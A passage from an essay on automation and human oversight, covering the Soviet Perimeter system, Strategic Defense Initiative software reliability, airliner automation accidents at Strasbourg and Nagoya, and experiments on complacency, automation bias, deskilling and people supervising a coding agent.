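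Part of the disagreement may come from the word "automatic". All accounts agree that the last step bypassed the missile crews, so an officer could call the system automatic even if people in the bunker had to start it. Korobushin's claim goes further, and the written evidence is against him. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a period of threat and announced to the enemy. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never ran in that mode. It is still unknown how much freedom the officers in the bunker had.

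The officers' freedom not to launch could have mattered a great deal if a single bomb had exploded in Moscow, whether by accident or through terrorism. The explosion could set off the sensors and cut off the General Staff at the same moment. This is a common-cause failure, because one event could satisfy launch conditions that look like independent checks. With an automatic trigger, the only remaining protection would be that nobody had activated the system beforehand. A former Soviet official told Podvig that living leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion. Officers in a bunker could make the same choice, though they would know very little about what had happened outside.

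Yarynich nevertheless argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who hears that missiles are coming and expects to die in ten minutes feels great pressure to launch at once. If he can activate Perimeter instead, he can wait to see whether the warning is true, knowing that retaliation will follow if it is. Automation is usually criticized for leaving people less time to decide, but in his account, automating a late step in the process gives the leader more time to judge the warning.

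Yarynich's argument is sound within its limits, and it does not require the enemy to know about Perimeter. Deterrence does require that, but the Soviet military kept the system secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator at the time as saying that nobody had ever told him about it. The benefit Yarynich described also depends on a leader trusting the machine enough to wait, and there is no public record of a Soviet leader doing so.

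The United States relied on people to solve the same problem. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the government and saw signs of nuclear explosions. These conditions were nearly the same as Perimeter's. The American arrangement needed less equipment, but it meant more people could start a nuclear war.

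### Whether anyone could trust the software

The designers of the Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test can confirm a probability that low. Computer scientists in the United States soon argued publicly about the same difficulty.

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The planners of this Strategic Defense Initiative hoped to hit many of the missiles in the first few minutes, before the missiles released their warheads. This left almost no time for a person to approve anything. Computers would have to find the missiles, tell them from decoys, assign weapons to them and check the results.

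David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on programs for navy aircraft, resigned from the Strategic Defense Initiative's advisory panel on computing in June 1985. He explained his reasons, chiefly the limits of testing, in a series of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and holds twenty, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold fifteen, because small changes in load have small effects. In software, changing one digit can send a program down a path that has never been run, so success in two cases doesn't guarantee success in a case between them, and a large program has far too many cases to test them all.

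Programmers normally make software reliable by letting people use it and fixing what goes wrong. Parnas argued that this would not work for a missile defence. Its designers would not know exactly what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and parts of the network would be under attack while it was operating. The first realistic test would be a war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. He did not think that better programming languages, artificial intelligence or mathematical proofs of correctness would solve the problem. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody knew how to write a specification that covered everything the enemy might do.

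The panel that Parnas had left, later known as the Eastport Study Group, defended the project but agreed that one tightly connected system would be too fragile. It proposed many battle stations that worked largely on their own, so that engineers could test them one at a time and a failure in one would not spread to the rest. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories, another defender, pointed to the American telephone network as an enormous computer-controlled system that worked very well. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's best-known operating system, also saw no reason why engineers could not build the software with existing methods.

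Parnas answered that the stations would still need one another's data to track missiles and pick out decoys, and that the program for a single station would already be too large to trust. Stations running the same program could also all fail from the same fault. The telephone network is a weaker comparison than it looks because it grew over decades, with millions of callers exposing its faults every day. Parnas said a missile defence could not go through that process.

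Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas in 1988, when it judged that the system would have a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The United States never built the system, so that judgement was never tested. Parnas was arguing against relying on the defence at all, not for replacing the machine with people, who could not have done the job in the time available.

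In 1987 the computer scientist Alan Borning applied similar reasoning to missile warning in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*. He reviewed the known false alarms and engineers' methods for preventing failures, such as spare equipment, careful testing and mathematical proof. He argued that none of these methods could rule out mistakes about conditions the designers had not imagined. The moonrise at Thule is a clear example. Borning therefore concentrated on policy, urging both sides not to depend on plans to launch their missiles on warning, before any enemy missiles had landed, because such plans require both computers and officers to be right within minutes.

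The Soviet record supports Borning on this point. Podvig thinks the decision to wait for explosions was perhaps the most important protection against false alarms, because no single officer or computer had to be right immediately. Waiting also meant risking most of the mobile launchers, since Soviet planners expected only about 15 per cent of them to survive an attack. American presidents were less willing to accept the risk of waiting, and the National Security Archive reports that successive administrations kept the option of a prompt launch.

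### How much the caught alarms prove

Brown concluded from the American alarms that the country should rely on its "human safeguards". People did stop all four of the alarms described here, but they also helped cause them. Only the 1980 alarm began with a broken component, and even then a poorly designed message caused much of the problem.

Officers judged 147 possible threats without a mistake in 1979 and early 1980, but that record does not rule out an error rate as high as 2 per cent. At that rate, they would still get through 147 in a row without a mistake about one time in 20. With nearly 100 such threats a year, they would make about two mistakes a year, though each would still have to get past the more senior officers.

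The record of false alarms is also biased toward cases that ended well, because an alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no historians to record it. Secrecy has hidden some of those cases too. Odom's (1978) *Daily Report Item*, which the government did not release until 2013, describes an alarm in June 1978 that a computer mistake caused and officers dismissed in seven minutes. Most of the known alarms also came when no crisis was under way. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan argues that the same alarms could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation.

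Near misses are better evidence because people survive to record them. If false alarms had often fooled the officers, there should be records of alarms that reached the president's conference before someone stopped them. Hart and Goldwater found no such alarms up to October 1980, which is evidence that the human safeguards worked, at least in peacetime.

There is no evidence about the opposite mistake, dismissing a real attack, because no such attack has ever occurred. Every officer who said "false alarm" was therefore right. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one, and the senators doubted whether the confused controllers of June 1980 could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, while the others recognised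 the order as a mistake and ignored it. They were right to do so, but a planner who needed those centres to respond to a real order could have taken their inaction as an argument for Perimeter.

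## Automation of airliner cockpits, 1980 to 1996

Airline pilots work with automation on every flight, so cockpits have produced far more evidence about the reliability claim than missile warning has. Autopilots became routine soon after the Second World War. In the early 1980s, Boeing's 757 and 767 and Airbus's A310 went much further, replacing many dials with screens and adding a flight management system, a computer that stores the route and can steer the aircraft along it.

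In 1996, the aviation journalist David Learmount wrote that manufacturers had wanted automation to reduce pilots' workload and make flying more accurate. They also wanted large aircraft to fly without a flight engineer, the third crew member, who looked after the engines and other systems. Jean-Pierre Daniel, who had worked on the A310's cockpit, recalled overpowering pressure from airlines to automate until the unions had no plausible case for keeping the engineer. Boeing also designed a three-person version of the 767 cockpit in case unions or regulators insisted on it.

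The makers also expected to improve safety. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, quotes a 1981 presidential task force that thought the new two-pilot aircraft might be safer than existing ones because they had more backup equipment and gave crews better information.

### Early doubts

Before these aircraft entered service, Wiener and Curry (1980), two researchers at a NASA laboratory, questioned the assumption that automation can eliminate human error. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, they thought it "highly questionable" that giving a job to a machine always made the whole system safer, and suspected that cockpit automation had already gone past the best level. They still expected real gains in safety from automation, and thought it would be a good investment even without them, since by one estimate a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise a large airline's profits by 23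 per cent.

Their most striking case was a Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft that took off from Los Angeles in March 1979. It had a device that detected a loss of power during take-off and turned the failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. The device was meant partly to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in its sensing mechanism broke, so it acted on the right-hand engine, which was working normally. This led the crew to shut down the left-hand engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

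In Denver in 1976, a false stall warning led the crew of a DC-9 to abandon a take-off at about 150 knots, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Near Miami in 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended slowly into the ground.

A few accidents are enough to disprove a claim that uses the word "always", but showing that automation had passed its best level would require accident rates at different levels of automation, which Wiener and Curry did not have. Instructors had noticed that pilots who relied on automatic equipment lost some flying skill, and one airline had doubled part of its training for co-pilots moving from the L-1011 to command of the older Boeing 707. But Wiener and Curry acknowledged that no accident report had yet cited this loss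 as a cause.

Wiener and Curry also distinguished two kinds of automation. Some machines, such as autopilots, control the aircraft while the pilot monitors them, and others, such as stall warnings, monitor while the pilot controls the aircraft. An airline can have a lot of one kind and little of the other.

They also suggested that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Like the Soviet officers who distrusted their warning computers, operators of a very unreliable machine expect it to fail and get plenty of practice at coping. A very reliable machine seldom requires them to step in. Operators can come to trust a machine in between and then be unprepared when it fails.

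### The tasks left for the operator

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned such worries into a general argument in 1983. She began with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and therefore wants to get rid of them. She objected first that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, and second that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is therefore an arbitrary collection of tasks, and designers give little thought to how anyone could do them.

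Automation leaves the operator mostly to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised manual skill. In studies of industrial plants, experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while novices overshot and had to correct themselves. Physical skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, even though taking over when something has gone wrong requires more skill than usual.

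The operator also needs to understand how the process behaves, which people learn by controlling it and forget without practice, and to have a picture of what is happening at the moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has to act without it. She added that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

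Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can keep watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

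Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to shut down by themselves where that was simple and cheap, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

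Her paper reviews other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, and reports no experiment of her own. It adds anecdotes, such as one about a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched to manual control. She had almost no figures on designer error, and explained that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because the numbers were hard to interpret. Some of her evidence favoured automation. In one pair of comparisons, people did better by hand on a single simple control task but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do.

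Her argument therefore explains how a handover can fail but not how often, and experimenters began testing her claims about monitoring and skill in the 1990s. Her argument also exposes a weakness in the earlier formula for risk, which treated the number of handovers and the chance of failing at one as independent. If Bainbridge is right, making handovers rarer makes each one more likely to fail. Automation may still reduce the overall risk. Suppose an improved autopilot cuts handovers from one flight in 100 to one in 1,000, while the pilot's chance of failing at each rises from one in ten to one in two. Failed handovers then fall only by half, from one flight in 1,000 to one in 2,000, even though handovers fall by a factor of ten.

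### Strasbourg, 1992

The new cockpits also made a different kind of failure common, called mode confusion. It occurs when an operator is wrong about which programmed mode a machine is in. An autopilot has many modes, and the same action by a pilot can have different effects in each.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud hit a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots had begun their descent at the right place, but the aircraft was losing height at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800.

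The A320's pilots set a descent by dialling a number on a panel. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have produced the correct rate. But the panel was in vertical speed mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute.

In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the Commission of Investigation could not establish the cause of the steep descent with certainty. It thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either confused the modes or set the wrong number, and very improbable that the panel had malfunctioned.

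On any of these explanations, the crew must have believed the aircraft was descending normally, although the instruments showed otherwise. The vertical speed was four times too high, the nose was unusually low and the aircraft was speeding up. But the controller's radar guidance had not lined the aircraft up with the approach, so the pilots suddenly had to correct their course and prepare for landing. Both concentrated on the horizontal path and left the vertical one to the autopilot. They also omitted many of the prescribed call-outs and the checks of height against distance.

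The cockpit's design made the error hard to spot. The main flight screen did not show the target the pilot had dialled. It indicated the mode in small letters and symbols, which a pilot had to look at directly and decode. The navigation screen showed the horizontal route clearly but did not show the descent or the high ground below. The Commission of Investigation criticised the crew's monitoring, but doubted that any amount of training could rule out such lapses. It recommended showing the target on the main screen and displaying the two kinds of value so that nobody could confuse them.

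### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand, in good weather. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) and Learmount describe what followed:

1. The co-pilot accidentally triggered a lever that selects go-around mode, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The engines sped up and the aircraft rose above its approach path.
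2. The crew continued the approach and switched on the autopilots, which were still in go-around mode and raised the nose.
3. On the captain's instructions, the co-pilot pushed hard on the control wheel. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to lower the nose. The autopilot countered by turning the stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of them, the other way until it reached its limit.
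4. The crew disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was and overpowered the elevators. An automatic anti-stall system then increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further.
5. The captain, who had taken over, gave up the landing. The aircraft climbed until its nose was 52 degrees above the horizon, stalled and fell, killing 264 people.

The crew at Nagoya were acting as if a firm enough push would bring the aircraft back to its approach path. In every other mode, pushing would have disconnected the autopilot, but European certification rules forbade this in go-around mode, so the autopilot stayed engaged in the wrong mode. The regulators had in mind automatic landings in near-zero visibility, where a pilot might need to break off at the last moment. They required pilots to disconnect the autopilot deliberately so that nobody would interfere with the manoeuvre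 by accident. American regulators had approved the opposite arrangement on other aircraft. The European authorities dropped the restriction in March 1996.

The cockpit displays indicated go-around mode, but nothing warned the crew directly that the stabiliser and the elevators were working against each other. Learmount infers from the pilots' actions that they never realised which mode they were in. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission says only that they did not sufficiently understand the mode change or the effects of overriding the autopilot, and it partly blames unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual. The commission's claim needs less evidence than Learmount's, since pilots can read the name of a mode without knowing how to leave it.

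Airbus had already designed a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by applying force to the control wheel. It had classed the change as recommended rather than mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet modified this aircraft.

At Nagoya, and probably at Strasbourg, the autopilot worked as designed for the mode it was in. No component failed and the system had not called for a handover, so these accidents don't fit either part of the earlier formula. Testing the autopilot alone would not have revealed the danger.

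### What researchers heard from pilots

Wiener then studied pilots' experience of the new aircraft, and in 1989 he reported the questions they asked about the automation, such as "What is it doing now?" He called automation clumsy when it added work at the busiest moments. Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on his work and on their own surveys, incident reports and simulator studies in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*.

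Crews in these studies generally discovered that they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than by reading the displays. By then they might have had little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the system changed its behaviour without an immediate command, the pilots did not fully understand how it worked, and it gave them little indication of what it would do next.

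Woods and Sarter observed such problems in the simulator. In service they occurred occasionally, usually without serious consequences, and contributed to only a few accidents. The simulator studies placed crews in specific situations to examine how they worked with the automation, so they are better evidence of how these mistakes arise than of how common they are. The many mistakes may have led to few accidents because most are harmless or, as Woods and Sarter argued, because skilled crews usually make up for poor design.

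Airline training managers said they did not have enough time to teach the new systems. Some taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service, which was nearly the opposite of what Bainbridge had advised.

After Nagoya, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a team of its own staff, European officials and outside researchers. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) reported "a universal message of concern" about mode awareness, covering every type of aircraft studied. Part of the problem was the number of modes, which could include five for descending alone. No airline that commented used all five, but each was wanted by at least one airline. Some modes changed without any action by the pilots, and the only sign might be a few letters on a screen that nobody was watching while the autopilot flew.

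The team also found that some pilots in difficulty had switched the automation on, whereas designers had assumed they would switch it off and fly by hand. The crew at Nagoya switched it on, and the crew of an Airbus A310 tried to do so moments before the plane crashed at Bucharest in 1995.

Learmount describes a problem other than mode confusion in the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. One of the pilots had entered what he thought was the code for a radio beacon on the approach. The computer's database named beacons differently from the printed charts, so the autopilot turned towards another beacon, far off course and across high ground, and the crew let it turn.

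The review included details of 24 accidents and serious incidents. Learmount counted 13 involving Airbus aircraft, six involving Boeing and three involving McDonnell Douglas. Comparing the makers would also require the number of flights by each maker's aircraft, and the FAA team considered the problems common to all the makers a larger threat than any one design. According to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, the team made 51 recommendations. They covered training and regulation as well as design.

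### The makers' reply

Designers told Woods and Sarter that the equipment had "performed as designed", that crews had behaved erratically, or that airlines had asked for the features in question. The autopilot at Nagoya did perform as designed, but that is a poor defence when people are criticising the design. Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's senior vice-president of engineering, conceded that engineers could always produce logic that seemed foolproof, but that pilots without time to think it through would sometimes misread it.

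The manufacturers' best evidence was the accident record. Boeing found that highly automated aircraft crashed less often than their predecessors, and the FAA team agreed that these aircraft generally had a better record. The team also said that automation had reduced or eliminated some types of crew error but introduced others. The accident rate could fall despite the new errors, and some of the fall may be due to other differences between newer and older aircraft.

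Reports of smaller mistakes were harder to interpret. About 60 per cent of the altitude errors reported to a confidential American system involved aircraft with the new cockpits. That would be evidence against these aircraft only if they made up less than 60 per cent of flights and their pilots were no more likely than other pilots to report mistakes.

Envelope protection, which Airbus introduced on the A320, supported a more specific case for automation. It stops a pilot from flying outside set limits, for example so slowly that the aircraft stalls. In principle this removes a whole class of accident, as long as the sensors and computers work. But it can also encourage pilots to take risks, and the FAA team listed possible overconfidence in the protection as a cause of the 1988 crash of an A320 at an air display at Habsheim in France.

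The evidence for the ground-proximity warning system is stronger. It sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or descending towards it too fast. Congress required it on American airliners from the mid-1970s. Billings reports a sharp fall in the number of crews flying serviceable aircraft into the ground. There was also some evidence, according to Billings, that near misses had replaced crashes, which would be expected if the alarm was making pilots pull up in time. Wiener and Curry also credit the device with a dramatic improvement, despite its many false alarms.

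The system monitors the pilots and leaves the flying to them, the arrangement favored in Fitts's 1951 report. Its success is good evidence that automation can prevent deaths from human error, but not that replacing the pilot would do so. The Air Inter A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had no such system, and the Commission of Investigation concluded that its absence deprived the crew of a last chance to notice their descent.

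## Experiments on people who supervise machines, 1993 to 2026

The ground-proximity system checks on the pilots, but in most automated systems a person checks on the machine. In one experiment, people working with a machine missed 24 events in 1,000, far more than their separate error rates would predict. The machine failed to announce 6 events in every 100, and people working without it overlooked 3 per cent of those same events. If people looked just as hard when the machine was running, the combination would be safer than either alone and would miss 3 per cent of those 6, or about 2 events in 1,000. This is the same independence assumption that fails for two copies of one program.

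### Complacency

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people would monitor reliable machines poorly. Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand noticed its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, then measured the effects of changes in the machine's reliability. Complacency here means watching a machine too little because it seems to be working.

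In one experiment, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for faults in other systems, and they had to catch any faults it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed low or stayed high throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant rate were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine's rate switched.

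When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that complacency arises partly because busy people shift their attention away from whatever seems to be working without them. The sessions were too short to show what happens after hours of monitoring with nothing else to do.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, despite conflicting evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without a computer aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and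 recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

The average results per person were:

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 correct | 83.03 correct |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 0.18 missed | 2.44 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | no advice given | 3.92 wrongly followed |
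| All 100 | 83.68 correct | 88.67 correct |

The aided group missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events and followed 65 per cent of the wrong advice, even though the correct information was on the same screen. All but one person followed wrong advice at least once.

According to the published article's summary, people without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events that the aid got wrong. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong, so overall it helped. But the aid alone was right 88 times in 100, and adding a person raised this by less than one. Someone who followed all the good advice, and otherwise did as well as the unaided group, would have scored nearly 100.

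The participants were students, and their aid was wrong far more often than cockpit equipment is, so the percentages do not apply to airliners. Skitka mentions that pilots in a related simulator study also showed the bias. The result may not reflect laziness. Alberdi et al. (2009), who reviewed this research, object that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss things when an alerting system stays silent.

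### Loss of skill

A supervisor who is paying attention may still have forgotten how to do the job. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots' manual flying skills had declined little, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls) turned off. When they flew arrivals that way, they left the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and missed the assigned speed on 7, compared with 4 missed speeds when the autopilot was flying.

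The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot completed the whole arrival and approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged by miles where to break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The experimenters also disabled the warnings that identify instrument failures. When they made one altimeter faulty, every pilot noticed something wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their altitude. When they blocked the airspeed sensors, a failure like the one that preceded the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

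The experimenters asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they don't. But they tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so they could not measure a decline. They describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Control skills survived well, but memory for procedures and similar mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Not flying at all is a harsher test than flying with an autopilot, though.

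Doctors provided the first direct before-and-after evidence about AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. They looked only at the 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

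This was an observational study, without random assignment of patients to the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the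 same as their starting rate.

The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided performance fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have changed how they searched, rather than lost the ability to search well. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one.

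### Cadets and coding agents

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked whether military training protects people from automation bias. They had 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

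When the AI's advice was wrong and the correct answer was visible, the West Point cadets followed the advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The experiment randomised the advice but could not randomise who was a cadet, so the gap may reflect who gets into West Point, or the three years between the surveys, rather than training. The experiment did not test whether people notice what an AI leaves out.

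Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The number of trials is about what the design would produce if the researchers counted every easy trial with AI advice.

People who supervise an AI agent have to judge a finished piece of work rather than a single recommendation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The experimenters had warned all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

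Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of almost eleven minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and less than six on tasks where they missed it.

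A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. No group wrote the code by hand, so the experiment does not show whether people would have made fewer mistakes without the agent.

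### Whether people watch a better machine less closely

The evidence that people supervise more reliable machines less well is less direct than it sounds, although researchers often describe this paradox. Parasuraman and colleagues found a difference between constant and varying reliability, which is not the same as a difference between high and low reliability. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy increases automation bias, but the comparison mixes accuracy with constancy.

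Other findings do point towards the paradox. According to the table of correlations for Skitka's first experiment, people who thought the aid often gave bad advice made fewer errors of both kinds, although she draws the opposite conclusion in her text. The coding participants were alert only briefly, which also fits the paradox, since one correct task may have been enough to restore their trust.

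Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show how the paradox could arise without anyone being careless. An organisation pays to keep its staff in practice. If it buys a better automatic checker, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker works, so the organisation sensibly pays for less practice. In their example, which uses invented inputs rather than measurements, the best checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent. When it breaks down, the staff at first catch only 21.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at the organisation with the weakest checker.

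Even if the paradox is real, a better machine can still be safer overall, as in the earlier autopilot example. Skitka's students missed 41 per cent of the events their aid failed to announce. An aid that failed to announce only 40 per cent as many events would let fewer through even if nobody watched it. The paradox matters most where supervisors used to catch nearly everything, because a drop in their vigilance can then let through many more events.

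### Remedies

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Those who learned about automation bias beforehand followed wrong advice an average of 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Learning about the bias did not help them notice unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify the advice made no reliable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message.

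A second person didn't help either. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, which may have distracted them, but the two people in each pair were looking at the same aid, which could mislead them both.

Varying the machine's reliability kept people alert in 1993, but making a safety system worse for ten minutes at a time would reduce the protection it provides. Forcing people to engage is more practical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI more often if they saw its decision before forming their own. The West Point experiment made everyone answer first, and even the public followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students did, but the tasks were too different to settle whether answering first helps. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the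 first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. The improvement may have come from this feedback or just from practice, since everyone got the feedback.

Periods of manual work address lost skill rather than inattention. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. American rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but this mainly exercises the control skills that Casner's pilots had kept. Casner and colleagues also recommend practising navigation and fault-finding. Yet pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on the simulated failures, perhaps because training tends to repeat a few familiar faults.

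### Laws that require a person

Many laws and policies respond to the risks of automation by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Ben Green, a policy researcher, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies therefore give false reassurance, make faulty algorithms look legitimate, and help agencies and vendors escape blame. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

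Green reviewed policies and other people's experiments, and "unable" is a stronger word than the experiments described here support. Skitka's students still caught more than half of the events that their aid failed to announce, and training reduced how often they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also argue that education can reduce the bias. But none of this justifies a rule that only requires someone to be present.

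Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and agree that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They would redesign the overseer's job rather than abandon it, adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, staff rotation and protected time to practise. Their position paper does not test whether these measures work with AI agents.

Gan and Gan want organisations to state which errors people must be able to catch without the machine, and to test whether they can. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers who know about automation bias, but does not specify how those overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. American rules for nuclear reactor operators are more specific. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.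 Every licensed operator must also pass an operating test each year.

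## Computer trading in place of traders, 1987 to 2026

Computer trading is a harder test of the reliability claim than most forms of automation, because people can rarely check an order before the program sends it. A trading program may have sent thousands of orders before its supervisor has read the first one, whereas a doctor can look again at what an AI has marked on a screen before acting on it.

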